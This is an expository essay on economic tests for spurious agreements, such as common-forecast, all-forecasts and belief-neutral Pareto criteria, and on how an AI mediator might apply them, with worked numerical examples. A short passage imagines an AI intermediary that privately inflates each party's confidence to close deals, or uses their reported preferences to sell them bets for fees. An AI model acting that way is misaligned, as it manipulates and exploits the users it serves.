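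People can start to disagree, and then bet against each other, after seeing the same public news. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), two traders each hold 5 units of a good in all three possible states. They interpret a public announcement differently, and both then prefer a trade that leaves one with 4.81, 5.30 and 4.81 units in the three states and the other with 5.19, 4.70 and 5.19. Although the amounts traded are small, the total is still 10 in every state, so the trade is a bet and no shared forecast can support it.

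The definition is strict, since hardly anyone's wealth is certain. Two friends who bet on a football match also face risks to their health and savings. Gilboa and colleagues suggest extending the result to such cases by considering only forecasts in which the match is independent of those other risks. Without that restriction, a mediator could invent a forecast in which one friend's team tends to win when her savings collapse, and the bet would pass as insurance.

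The result also depends on people treating probabilities as expected utility theory assumes. Some people give extra weight to small chances of very good or very bad results. In *Betting Under Common Beliefs*, Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026) study a group in which one person distorts probabilities and everyone else maximizes expected utility. They all start from the same probabilities, and the group as a whole faces no risk. The paper shows that betting can still be Pareto-optimal, because the distortion has much the same effect as a difference in forecasts.

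A mediator that assumed expected utility would reject such a bet, but conflicting forecasts would not be why people wanted it. Telling them that they disagreed about the odds would be false, and sharing evidence would not help. Beissner and colleagues consider a different remedy, teaching the person enough statistics or finance to bring their weights closer to the real probabilities. They compare the cost of this teaching with its benefit.

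*No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* (2021) argues that the original test may be too narrow when people can't put precise probabilities on events, because some trades make sense for people who share the same uncertainty about the odds, even though no single set of probabilities would justify them. A mediator should therefore be more cautious about relying on a failed test when the parties say they have no idea how likely an event is.

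### What a failed agreement gives away

An observer can also learn about the parties' forecasts from an agreement that fails the test. Suppose the buyer and the seller in the jersey dispute both accept the referee, and the observer knows how they score the possible results. Even if neither has revealed a forecast, the observer can infer that each rates their own chance of winning above 60%, since otherwise they would have preferred the half refund.

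The onlooker can now offer them a side bet in which the loser of the ruling pays the winner $10. Each expects to gain more than 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10 = $2. If the sum is small enough that neither worries about the risk, both will accept even if the onlooker charges each of them $1 for arranging the bet. The onlooker then makes $2 whichever way the referee rules.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that something like this is possible whenever an act that everyone wants fails the second condition. An observer can design a bet using only the parties' utilities, with side payments that add up to zero in every state. If the parties' wealth doesn't otherwise depend on the state, they will accept some amount of this bet whatever forecasts led them to agree to the original act. In a large group, the bet may involve only some members, but the observer doesn't need to know who disagrees with whom. Since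 those who accept strictly prefer to bet, the observer can charge them a small fee and make a certain profit.

An agreement that passes the test doesn't provide this opportunity. When Barry accepts the start-up deal, an observer learns only that he puts the chance of success above 1/6. The observer learns even less from Agnes's acceptance. Barry and Agnes may have the same forecast, and two people with the same forecast who don't enjoy risk won't bet against each other.

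In a footnote, Gilboa and colleagues imagine automated bookies that watch trades and quickly offer bets to the people who made them. They say their result "fortunately" falls short of a practical way to make money from this. One obstacle is that an outsider rarely knows the traders' utilities. An AI that handles both sides of many deals would be much better placed to offer such bets, because its users tell it what they want so that it can negotiate for them.

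Suppose that in Anthropic's office marketplace, where Claude agents acted for both sides, someone who expected their old bicycle to break soon sold it to a buyer who expected it to last. A marketplace operator that noticed this could sell the seller a contract that pays out if the bicycle breaks and the buyer one that pays out if it doesn't, and keep a fee from each. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone did this, but an operator that collected information to find good trades would often also have enough to find disagreements it could profit from.

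*Who Should Know What?* (2026), which studies how much information AI agents should have when they trade, mentions a mediator that receives exact information and builds an agreement without revealing the parties' preferences to the agents. Such a mediator could run the common-forecast test on every deal before proposing it. It could also use that information to design bets against its users, so keeping preferences secret from the other side doesn't protect people from the mediator. A simple safeguard would be to prohibit the operator from taking part in, or earning fees from, bets between the people it serves.

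The stakes are higher when people use AI for investments, where most deals depend on an uncertain future. *Who Should Know What?* cites a 2025 survey by Lloyds Banking Group in which 56% of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the previous year. Of these, 37% had used it for investment research and recommendations, or about one in five UK adults.

An intermediary can also create the disagreement it profits from. Gayer and colleagues say they would be troubled by a financial intermediary that could balance its books only by telling one client why a stock is sure to rise and another why it is sure to fall. An AI that talks to each side in private could easily do the same, especially if its developer rewarded it for closing deals. It could encourage the buyer to think the referee would favour her and the seller to think the opposite. Both would then accept more readily. The deal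 would still fail the test, because raising their confidence does not change what they gain or lose in each state.

### Why small steps can defeat the test

Mediators often improve a deal in stages, and each change can pass the test even though the final deal fails. Gayer and colleagues give an example with two parties and two states. The first party is certain of state 1, and the second is certain of state 2. The table shows what each draft is worth to them compared with no deal.

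| Draft | First party, state 1 | First party, state 2 | Second party, state 1 | Second party, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First draft | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Second draft | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Let *p* be the chance of state 1. The first party prefers the first draft to no deal if *p* is above 1/3, and the second party does if *p* is below 2/5. Both would prefer it if they shared a forecast of 35%, so the first draft passes the test. The first party prefers the second draft to the first if *p* is above 3/5, and the second party does if *p* is below 2/3. Both would prefer it if they shared a forecast of 65%, so the second draft also passes.

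If the mediator compares the second draft with no deal, however, the first party needs *p* above 1/2 and the second needs it below 1/2. The two steps passed only because they relied on different forecasts, 35% for one and 65% for the other, and nobody could hold both at once.

Under some strong assumptions about which results are possible, Gayer and colleagues show that a mediator can reach any agreement all the parties want through a series of steps that each pass. But they also prove that no series of passing steps can lead to a bet if every step only redistributes what the parties already have and their starting amounts don't depend on the state. The first step would be a bet, and so would fail.

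An AI mediator that redrafts terms until everyone accepts should therefore compare the latest draft with the situation before negotiations began, not just with the previous draft. This takes one more calculation but no extra information. An overseer should apply the same rule to a series of small contracts between the same parties, since they may add up to a deal that would have failed the test as a single contract.

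The starting point also affects when an overseer can use the test. If Ann and Bill have already made their bet, a proposal to cancel it won't pass, because both still expect to win. The test can therefore help an overseer refuse a new bet before the parties sign, but it gives no grounds for undoing an existing one.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is only as reliable as the utilities the parties report. In the jersey dispute, the proposal to use the referee fails the test because each side values the half refund at 60. Suppose the buyer wants the referee and says a half refund is worth only 35 to her. She would then appear to need a chance of winning above 35%. The seller still needs her chance to be below 40%, so a shared forecast of 37% would seem to favour both, and the deal would pass. The buyer can do this without saying anything about her forecast, so a scoring rule would not deter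 her.

Gilboa and colleagues suggest a way round this for financial markets. A regulator could choose standard utility functions for different types of institution, treating pension funds as more risk-averse than investment banks, and investment banks as more risk-averse than hedge funds. Institutions that wanted approval for a large deal would then have to produce a single forecast under which none of them loses. They present this as a possible scenario and are cautious about recommending policy. The Global Network for Advanced Management's *A Step Toward More Responsible Trade in Financial Markets* (2015), which draws on an interview with Gilboa, notes that the paper doesn't claim to offer practical advice on regulation.

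Standard utilities would suit an AI that handles many similar deals about money. They would suit a family dispute or a quarrel between colleagues less well, because what people want varies too much. In those cases, a mediator could adjust the reported values a little to see whether the verdict changes. The referee's pass in the example above depends on the buyer's figure being below 40, which is a good reason to ask her about it again.

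The verdict also depends on the list of states, which everyone has to share. Gilboa and colleagues point out that adding a state in which the act brings everyone "eternal bliss" would make any act pass. A less extreme state can also make an act pass. Suppose someone adds a state in which the duel leads to a lasting friendship worth 100 to each man. If the other two states are equally likely, both men gain from the duel as long as the chance of friendship is above about 2%. The duel then passes even if neither man believes the friendship is possible, because the test allows any forecast over the states on the list.

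Whoever writes the list therefore has a good deal of power over the result, and an AI mediator will often write it itself. The list of outcomes gave the mediator similar power in the dessert example. As a precaution, a mediator could ask the parties to approve the list before making any proposals, and could include only states that at least one of them considers possible.

That precaution wouldn't be enough in an example from *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017). Alice and Bob are considering buying a pillow for $90 without knowing what is inside it. Both think there is a 10% chance that it contains goose down. If it does, they could resell it for $150 and share the cost and the proceeds. Otherwise it contains ordinary feathers or polyester, and they bet on which. The loser pays the winner $10 and also pays for the pillow.

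| Filling | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose down | 10% | 10% | $30 | $30 |
| Feathers | 10% | 80% | −$100 | $10 |
| Polyester | 80% | 10% | $10 | −$100 |

Alice and Bob each expect to gain $1, so both agree. If the shared forecast keeps their 10% for goose down, they would together expect to lose $75 whatever the probabilities of the other two fillings, so they could not both expect to gain. But the deal passes the common-forecast test if the shared forecast can give goose down a much higher probability. Qu uses 70%, with 20% for feathers and 10% for polyester, which gives Alice an expected gain of $2 and Bob $13. For both to expect a gain, a shared forecast has to put goose down above 60%, although they agree that it is only 10% likely.

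Qu proposes that the shared forecast should keep any probability the parties already agree on, a rule under which the pillow bet fails. He argues that outsiders usually justify interfering with a deal by pointing out that the parties' forecasts conflict, and that this reason doesn't apply to the forecasts they share.

Gilboa and colleagues defended allowing any forecast. They argued that when two people disagree, at least one must be wrong, and it is then hard to rule out that both are wrong, even about what they agree on. The horse race partly supports this argument, since Carol and Dan both gave each bet a 50% chance and were both mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues also wanted a cautious test that rejects an agreement only when no shared forecast could justify it.

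For the pillow, though, Qu's rule seems more sensible. Nobody has suggested that goose down is more common than Alice and Bob think, and the only reason to raise its probability from 10% to over 60% is to make the deal pass. A mediator can catch such cases by showing the parties the forecast that supports their agreement and asking whether any of them finds it believable. But to do this, or to apply Qu's rule, the mediator has to find out what the parties expect, and one of the main advantages of the common-forecast test is that it doesn't require this.

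## Stricter tests that use the parties' own forecasts

The common-forecast test passes a deal if any forecast would support it, including one that nobody holds. A mediator that has asked the parties for their forecasts can apply stricter tests. It can check whether the deal looks good to everyone under each party's forecast, or whether it wastes something under every forecast between theirs.

### Would everyone gain under everyone's forecast?

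Gayer and colleagues introduce the all-forecasts test with a conversation between Ann, who wants to bet against Bill, and her father. He trusts her judgement, but if her forecast is right, then Bill's is wrong and she is profiting from his mistake. He says that, in good faith, she should have told Bill to stay away.

An act passes the all-forecasts test if it meets two conditions:

1. Every affected party prefers the act to the alternative, judging by its own forecast.
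2. Every affected party would also gain under each of the other parties' forecasts.

If an act passes the all-forecasts test, nobody who agrees to it thinks that anyone else is mistaken to agree. The arithmetic is simple, with one calculation for each pairing of a party's utilities with a party's forecast, so two parties need four calculations and ten need a hundred. But the mediator has to know everyone's forecasts as well as their utilities, whereas the common-forecast test needs only the utilities. Any act that passes the all-forecasts test also passes the common-forecast test, because under any one party's forecast the act is expected to benefit everyone.

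Agnes and Barry's start-up passes the test. If the chance of success is 30%, as Barry believes, Agnes's expected gain is $1.5 million and Barry's is $0.8 million. If it is 90%, as Agnes believes, their expected gains are $4.5 million and $4.4 million.

Gayer and colleagues then change the story. Ada also has an idea for a company and gives it a 90% chance of success, but it would require her to work about 16 hours a day for three years. Babbage, an investor who gives it a 30% chance, would put up the $1 million. If the company succeeds, they split a profit of $9 million. The paper doesn't assign a dollar value to Ada's work, so suppose it costs her the equivalent of $3 million.

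- By her own forecast, Ada expects 0.9 × 4.5 − 3 = $1.05 million.
- By Babbage's forecast, Ada would expect 0.3 × 4.5 − 3 = −$1.65 million.
- By his own forecast, Babbage expects 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.65 million.

The deal passes the common-forecast test, because both would want it if they shared a forecast of 90%, but it fails the all-forecasts test. Gayer and colleagues imagine Babbage saying he is glad there are people like Ada but would tell his own daughter she was making a mistake.

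It isn't clear that a mediator should stop Ada. She may know more about her company than Babbage does, and many founders are more optimistic than the people who fund them. Qu warns that tests this strict would block many more trades and might depress economic activity. Gayer and colleagues are also cautious. They would start with the common-forecast test when regulating finance, and they mention the all-forecasts test only as a possible second step.

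The stricter test is more useful for deals that combine insurance with a bet. In the earlier example, the hill farmer earns 9 in a wet year and 3 in a dry one, and the valley farmer earns the reverse. They agree that whoever has the good year will give 2 to the other. If both value money logarithmically (a standard way to model people who value an extra unit less the more they have), the hill farmer wants the deal if the chance of a wet year is below 67%, and the valley farmer wants it if that chance is above 33%.

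If the hill farmer puts the chance of a wet year at 60% and the valley farmer puts it at 40%, the deal passes both tests. Each pays in the kind of year they think more likely, so they can only be doing it for the insurance. If the hill farmer instead says 10% and the valley farmer says 90%, each expects to receive the payment almost every year. The deal still passes the common-forecast test because it reduces risk, but it fails the all-forecasts test because each farmer expects the other to lose money.

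A deal that fails the all-forecasts test also can't pass by being split into small steps. If every redraft passes, then by each party's forecast every change benefits everyone, so the final draft also benefits everyone compared with the starting point. The earlier deal that reached a bet in two passing steps would fail this test at its first draft. The parties were certain of opposite states, and the first party loses 1 in the state that the second party is sure will occur.

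Asking the parties for forecasts gives them something new to lie about. Babbage could get Ada's deal approved by claiming to give the company a 70% chance, because at 70% she would expect to gain $0.15 million. A scoring rule with a large enough charge would discourage this.

### The pillow bet

The belief-neutral test comes from Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. Their main example is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what is inside a pillow. (Qu's goose-down example is a variation on it.) Joe is 90% sure the filling is natural, while Bob thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is. Whoever is wrong will pay the other $100. They can find out only by cutting the pillow open, and a replacement costs $50. In their 2012 slides with the same title, the two men share that cost.

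| Filling | Joe's gain | Bob's gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | $75 | −$125 | −$50 |
| Artificial | −$125 | $75 | −$50 |

Each man expects to gain 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125 = $55, yet together they are certain to lose $50. In the 2014 paper, the winner buys the new pillow, so each man expects to gain $35, but they still lose $50 together.

The bet fails the common-forecast test because Joe needs the chance of a natural filling to be above 62.5% and Bob needs it to be below 37.5%. This gives a mediator grounds for not relying on the agreement, but it doesn't establish that the men would be better off without the bet, and by their own forecasts neither would be. Brunnermeier and colleagues want to be able to call the bet wasteful without deciding who is right about the pillow.

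They do this by judging the whole arrangement under every weighted average of the parties' forecasts, which here means every probability from 10% to 90% of a natural filling.

- An arrangement is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under each of these forecasts, some alternative would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off.
- It is *belief-neutral efficient* if there is no such alternative under any of these forecasts.
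- If neither is true, the test gives no verdict.

The better alternative can differ from one forecast to the next. Under Joe's forecast, the wager transfers an average of $80 from Bob to Joe. If Bob handed over $80 instead, the pillow would survive and each man would be $25 better off than with the bet. Under Bob's forecast, an $80 payment from Joe to Bob would do the same. At even odds, both would be better off leaving the pillow alone, with no payment. The bet is therefore belief-neutral inefficient. Not betting is belief-neutral efficient, because no payment between the two men could help one without hurting the other.

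Alice and Bob's betting policy for the cake is also belief-neutral inefficient, because at every chance of a red cake from 10% to 90%, either the even split or a suitable wheel improves on it. The even split is belief-neutral efficient, which gives a designer who can't choose among the wheels a reason to use it. But giving Alice the whole cake every time is also belief-neutral efficient, since any change would make her worse off, so passing the test doesn't show that a division is fair.

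### What the belief-neutral test assumes

Unlike the common-forecast and all-forecasts tests, the belief-neutral test can count against an arrangement that every party prefers to the alternatives. Brunnermeier and colleagues defend this by extending the libertarian principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. Joe expects to gain $55 and expects Bob to lose $105, while Bob expects the reverse. So each man believes he is harming the other more than he is helping himself. The paper calls this an externality, the economist's word for a cost imposed on somebody else, although one of its three authors disagrees with this use of the word, according to a footnote.

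To apply the test, an overseer needs the parties' utilities and forecasts, and a list of the alternatives open to them. Brunnermeier and colleagues also require the overseer to be sure that some of the forecasts are distorted. Joe and Bob might be betting for fun, which could justify the cost of a pillow, so the overseer should first ask them whether they are. It can also look for evidence that rules out other explanations. For example, people often invest heavily in their own employer's shares and tend to lose money by doing so. They can't be hedging, because that would mean investing elsewhere, and if they had inside knowledge they ought to make money. The remaining explanation is that they are too optimistic.

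An AI mediator will often lack evidence of this kind. Brunnermeier and colleagues focus on people who process information badly and set aside those who started with different forecasts. If the parties' forecasts still differ after they exchange evidence, the mediator may be unable to tell whether the cause is poor reasoning or different starting points. It can still calculate the belief-neutral verdict, but it has less right to use that verdict to overrule the parties.

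The paper describes its approach as collective paternalism because it detects only harm that comes from disagreement. If one investor puts most of her savings into a single company, the test does not flag her choice, however rash it seems. The test can also miss the damage when all the parties share a false belief.

Facts that the parties agree on can narrow the range of forecasts. Brunnermeier and colleagues imagine motorists who all know the average accident rate, but each believes the accidents will happen to other people. None wears a seat belt, although each can see that the average motorist should. An overseer who uses only forecasts that match the agreed accident rate can evaluate a seat-belt law without identifying which drivers are overconfident.

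Sometimes the test's result depends on who is right. In another version of the pillow bet, Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains something poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow would bring him a benefit of $100. If Joe is right, he wins and pays for a new pillow. Together the two men lose $50 if the pillow is harmless and gain $100 if it is poisonous, so the bet is worthwhile overall if the chance of poison is above one in three. Joe puts that chance at 10% and Bob at 90%, so the test is inconclusive, and in such cases Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening. The bet fails the common-forecast test, because Joe gains only if the chance of poison is below one in three and Bob only if it is above, even though it may be worth finding out what is in the pillow.

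### Forecasts that nobody holds

The stricter tests use only forecasts within the range of the parties' own. Gilboa and colleagues give one example where this restriction seems a weakness and another where it seems a strength.

In the first example, Amy and Bruce both prefer a new act to the status quo.

| State | Amy's probability | Bruce's probability | Amy's gain | Bruce's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
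| 1 | 40% | 30% | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 30% | 32.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 37.5% | −1 | 0 |

Amy gains on average if state 1 is likelier than state 3, and Bruce gains if state 2 is likelier than state 1. Both can therefore gain under a shared forecast only if it makes state 2 likelier than state 3. Amy thinks those two states are equally likely and Bruce thinks state 3 is likelier, so no average of their forecasts meets this condition. But both gain under a forecast of 32.5% for state 1, 37.5% for state 2 and 30% for state 3, so the act passes the common-forecast test. It fails the all-forecasts test because Amy would expect to lose 0.075 under Bruce's forecast and Bruce would expect to lose 0.1 under Amy's.

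Gilboa and colleagues liken each forecast to a statistical estimate, which has a margin of error. The margins around two estimates usually extend outside the range between them. This is a good argument here because the forecast that supports the act differs from Bruce's by at most 7.5 percentage points in any state, and few people can judge a probability that precisely.

The second example is more of a problem for the common-forecast test. Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of money and are thinking of investing them together. In state 1, Abigail ends up with 3 and Bart with nothing. In state 2, Bart gets 3 and Abigail gets nothing. In state 3, each gets 4. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest.

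If state 3 is impossible, as both believe, they can't both be right to invest, because Abigail needs state 1 to be more than two-thirds likely and Bart needs the same of state 2. The investment still passes the common-forecast test, because under a shared forecast that makes all three states equally likely, each would expect about 2.33. Any forecast that favours both must give state 3 a probability above 20%.

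Gilboa and colleagues defend this result too, arguing that people who contradict each other may also be wrong about what they agree on, which here is that state 3 can't happen. But doubting that a state is impossible is not a reason to think it more than 20% likely. I would not count this as a pass unless someone can explain how state 3 might come about.

Qu's rule requires the shared forecast to keep any probability that the parties agree on, and it gives different results for the two examples. Abigail and Bart both give state 3 a probability of zero, so the shared forecast must do the same, and the investment fails the test. Amy and Bruce don't agree on the probability of any state or pair of states, so the rule excludes nothing and their act passes.

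These seem the right answers, but the rule is fragile. If Bruce's figures were 29%, 30% and 41%, he would still want the act, but he and Amy would then agree on exactly 30% for state 2. Bruce's side of the bargain would need state 1 to be below 30%, while Amy's would need it to be above 35%, so the act would fail. A change of 2.5 points in one answer shouldn't matter so much. A mediator that uses the rule should treat near matches in probability like exact ones, and check whether small changes in the figures would alter the verdict.

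### The verdicts compared

The belief-neutral verdict depends on what else the parties could do, so the table gives it twice. One column assumes they can only choose between the act and the status quo. The other assumes they can also pay each other a fixed sum, which makes sense only in the examples about money.

| Case | Common-forecast test | All-forecasts test | Belief-neutral test, act or status quo only | Belief-neutral test, with payments |
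|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | Fails | Fails | No verdict | Does not apply |
| Oil bet | Fails | Fails | Efficient | Efficient |
| Start-up (Agnes and Barry) | Passes | Passes | Efficient | Efficient |
| Pillow bet | Fails | Fails | No verdict | Inefficient |
| Amy and Bruce | Passes | Fails | No verdict | Does not apply |
| Abigail and Bart | Passes | Fails | No verdict | Inefficient |

The oil bet is belief-neutral efficient, even though Ann and Bill are betting against each other. They have two dollars between them before and after the bet, and neither minds risk, so nothing is lost. If either of them disliked risk, or if the bet cost anything to arrange, it would be belief-neutral inefficient. A mediator should therefore not rely on this test to tell whether an agreement is spurious, because the test detects waste and some spurious agreements waste nothing.

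The duel gets no verdict for a different reason. If the first man has an 85% chance of winning, he would lose an expected gain of 0.10 if the duel were called off, so backing down is not better for both. Brunnermeier and colleagues offer another version of the test, which adds up the parties' utilities, for overseers who are prepared to say how much each party counts. If the two men count equally, the total is −4 whoever wins, so the duel is worse than backing down under every forecast.

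Adding alternatives can also turn an efficient deal into an inefficient one. Suppose Barry could buy Agnes's idea for a fixed sum. Agnes dislikes risk and Barry doesn't mind it, so whatever the chance of success, some price would suit both better than sharing the profit. The start-up deal would then be belief-neutral inefficient. An investor might still want Agnes to keep a stake so that she has a reason to work hard. An AI that drew up the list of alternatives could miss this kind of constraint and reject a sensible contract.

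### When the parties give ranges

So far each party has named a single probability for each state. Many people would rather give a range, such as 20% to 80%, and their choices depend on how they use it. A cautious person might judge each act by the forecast in her range that is least favourable to it. Another might prefer one act to another only if it is better under every forecast in the range, and otherwise reserve judgement.

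Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) show in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* that two parties can have the same range and still agree for conflicting reasons. A country is considering an expensive system to protect its fish from predators that will arrive if the sea warms by 3 degrees or more. With less warming, the system would only reduce the catch. The technology industry expects 2 degrees but supports the system because it would be the seller. The fishing industry expects at least 4 degrees and wants to save the fish. The fishing industry would object if it shared the technology industry's forecast.

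Suppose that both industries think anything from 2 to 4 degrees is possible, and both judge by the worst case. They still agree, because the fishing industry now wants the system as protection against the worst. Danan and colleagues call this *spurious hedging*. They point out that the support could easily disappear, because the fishermen would no longer need the system if a neighbouring country promised to let them use its safe waters after a large temperature rise.

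Danan and colleagues respond by counting a party's preference only if it holds under every forecast in that party's range. The fishing industry's preference then doesn't count, because the system would harm it if the sea warmed by only 2 degrees. An overseer who respects every agreement between preferences that pass this test can use only forecasts within the range of every party whose interests it considers. If one party says 20% to 50% and another says 40% to 70%, the overseer has to stay between 40% and 50%. If the ranges don't overlap, it has to ignore somebody's interests. To avoid this, Danan and colleagues suggest respecting agreement only about acts whose possible outcomes everyone ranks the same way. The overseer may then use any average of forecasts from the parties' ranges.

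*No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* extends the common-forecast test to people who judge by the worst case, so it accepts more agreements that come from caution. In a simplified version of an example from Danan and colleagues, two people can each take half of a prize or let an uncertain event decide who gets all of it. Both think the event has a chance somewhere between 25% and 75%, so in the worst case each has only a 25% chance of winning, and both prefer the sure half. The shared range supports this choice for both people, but no single forecast does, because the person who wins if the event happens would need its chance to be below 50% and the other would need it to be above 50%.

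Danan and colleagues would call this agreement spurious, because each person fears a different forecast. I find that hard to accept in the prize example, because both people want to avoid a gamble that neither understands, and neither is counting on the other to lose. The fishing example is more troubling, since one industry would profit from the other's fear. A mediator can reasonably respect shared caution when it leads the parties away from a gamble, and look more closely when one side is selling the protection.

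*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* examines a weaker sort of agreement, in which nobody says yes. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to each. In one state the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both put the probability of the first state between 20% and 80%.

Ann gains from the reform only if that chance is above 70%, and Bob gains only if it is below 30%. Their shared range includes both possibilities, so neither can say that the status quo is definitely at least as good as the reform. They agree only on this doubt, and Ann is thinking of an 80% chance, at which she would gain 10, while Bob is thinking of a 20% chance, at which he would gain 10. But the reform would leave them 40 worse off in total in either state, so an overseer who gave them equal weight would choose the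 status quo. The paper proves that an overseer who respected every shared doubt of this kind would usually have to ignore everyone's interests except one person's, even if all the parties had the same range.

An AI that treats a lack of objections as consent can mistake shared uncertainty for agreement. Two users who both say they "can't rule out" a plan may share only that uncertainty, and each may be thinking of the case in which the other loses.

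An overseer has more reason to respect shared doubts when people want the same thing. Suppose the reform would give both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second. Ann puts the probability of the first state at 60% to 80%, and Bob puts it at 20% to 30%. The reform is worthwhile only above 70%, so neither is confident in it. The averaging rule from Danan and colleagues would allow an overseer to settle on 80%, the most optimistic figure, and go ahead. The newer paper would require the overseer to consider at least one forecast between 30% and 60%, and so to share the politicians' doubts.

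The paper also extends the all-forecasts test to ranges. An act passes if it is at least as good for every party under every forecast in every party's range. Suppose Agnes gives her start-up a 70% to 95% chance and Barry gives it 15% to 45%. Barry needs a chance of at least 1/6 (about 17%), so the deal fails at the 15% end of his own range. If his range started at 20%, the deal would pass. Wider ranges therefore make the test harder to pass, so a mediator should ask whether a party really believes the extreme figures or added them to be safe.

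### Matching the test to the stakes

None of these papers is about AI mediators, so the following advice is an inference from the theory.

The common-forecast test is probably enough for small deals that the parties can easily undo. It needs the least information and blocks the fewest useful trades. The mediator should still ask whether anyone believes the forecast that supports the deal. Amy and Bruce might well say yes, but Abigail and Bart would have to explain state 3.

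The all-forecasts test makes more sense when a mistake would be serious or permanent, or when someone is acting with other people's money. Gayer and colleagues are particularly concerned about pension funds, whose members have not chosen the forecasts that their managers bet on. An AI delegate is in a similar position to those managers if its user never sees the forecast behind a trade. Failing the test need not end the negotiation. In Ada's case, the mediator could ask Babbage for permission to tell her that he puts the chance of success at 30%, and she could then decide whether three years of work were still worth it.

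The belief-neutral test is better suited to reviewing an existing arrangement, such as the policy of a shared agent that has been settling bets between its users. It is the only one of the three tests that can recommend replacing such a policy while the parties still expect to win. An overseer should use it this way only with a realistic list of alternatives and good evidence that a party's forecast is mistaken. If the parties give their forecasts as ranges, the overseer should include the ends of those ranges, since a policy that looks wasteful at every central estimate may be worth keeping if one party's worst-case forecast turns out to be right.

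## Judging the act by one combined forecast

The tests help an AI decide how much an agreement should count, but the AI may also have to rank the options itself. A mediator has to choose which draft to propose, and a shared agent has to act even when the belief-neutral test is inconclusive. To rank options by expected utility, the AI needs one forecast and one set of weights on the parties' interests. One modest rule for choosing both is that the AI should never rank two options against the wishes of everyone it serves. When the parties differ in both their forecasts and their values, an AI can generally follow this rule only by working, in effect, for one of them.

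### Why respecting every agreement means serving one party

Suppose an AI gives the first duellist's utility a weight of *w* and the second's a weight of 1 − *w*. The duel is then worth *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × (−5) = 6*w* − 5 to the AI if the first man would win, and 1 − 6*w* if the second would. Backing down is worth 0. The AI can favour the duel under some forecast only if one of the duel's two values is positive, which requires *w* to be above 5/6 or below 1/6. It can therefore agree with both men that they should fight only if it puts more than 5/6 of the weight on one of them.

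Usually the AI has to lean even more strongly toward one man before it favours the duel. If it gives the first man 90% of the weight, it must think he has a better than 92% chance of winning, which may be higher than his own estimate. If it adopts his estimate of 85%, it has to give him about 98% of the weight.

If the AI must respect unanimity over every possible choice, not just the duel, it can't compromise between the parties' forecasts. Suppose Carol gives rain tomorrow an 80% chance and Dan gives it 20%. The AI must choose between promising Carol an opera ticket if it rains and promising her one if a wheel stops on red. Carol prefers the rain promise when red has less than an 80% chance, and the wheel promise when red has more. Dan has no interest in the ticket, so he doesn't mind either way. If Carol's interests count at all, the AI can follow her preference in all these choices only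 by giving rain exactly 80% itself. By the same argument, a football ticket that only Dan wants would require the AI to give rain exactly 20%. The AI can't hold both forecasts, so it has to give Carol or Dan no weight.

Economists have proved several versions of this result. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that a group forms its forecast only from its members' forecasts and its values only from their values. They also required the group to adopt any forecast that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. Only a procedure that copies one member's forecast meets these conditions.

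Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion in Savage's model. He found that one party must dictate under weak versions of the Pareto principle, and that no solution exists under a strong version, in which the AI must side with Carol whenever she has a preference and Dan has none. In the ticket example, the strong version stops the AI from ignoring either of them, so it can't solve the problem by picking a dictator.

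The theorem has exceptions. If everyone has the same forecast, the AI can use it and add up the parties' utilities, as Harsanyi showed. Brandl notes that the problem also disappears if everyone has the same utility function. An AI that serves a team with one shared goal can average the members' forecasts and never go against a unanimous preference, because an act's expected utility under the average forecast is the average of the members' expected utilities for that act. Mongin found that other compromises may exist when the parties' forecasts or utilities are not independent, for example when one party's utilities are a mixture of two others'.

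### Does uncertainty about the odds help?

When parties are unsure of their forecasts and give ranges that overlap, Danan and colleagues' result allows an AI to give weight to everyone by using only forecasts in the overlap. The result treats every forecast in a party's range as equally plausible. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, the economist Kensei Nakamura studies parties who find some forecasts more plausible than others.

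In his model, each party gives every possible forecast an allowance, which is zero for the forecasts the party finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. A party counts one act as at least as good as another if, under every forecast, it falls short of the other by no more than that forecast's allowance. So someone who finds a drought barely plausible will still favour an act that does somewhat worse in a drought.

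Nakamura proves that if the AI respects every unanimous preference, its allowance for each forecast must be at least as large as any party's allowance for that forecast multiplied by the party's weight. The AI must find some forecast most plausible, and its allowance for that forecast is zero. Every party with a positive weight must then also have an allowance of zero for it. So the AI can give every party a positive weight only if they all share a most plausible forecast.

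Suppose Carol and Dan both consider any chance of rain from 30% to 70% possible, but Carol finds 50% most plausible and Dan finds 51% most plausible. If neither accepts the other's figure as equally plausible, the AI has to ignore one of them. Nakamura gets this result even though his model allows the AI to leave some options unranked and to have preferences that aren't transitive.

The theorem does not measure how much harm an AI would do by overruling parties who agree. When their forecasts differ by one percentage point, the AI has to overrule them only on choices that depend on that small difference, and doing so loses little unless the stakes are enormous. When the forecasts are 80% and 20%, the AI will have to overrule them on choices that matter.

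### Respecting agreement only where the odds are agreed

Gilboa and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by using the rule described earlier, which covers only acts for which all parties agree on the probability of each outcome. The formal version requires the AI to be indifferent between two such acts if every party is.

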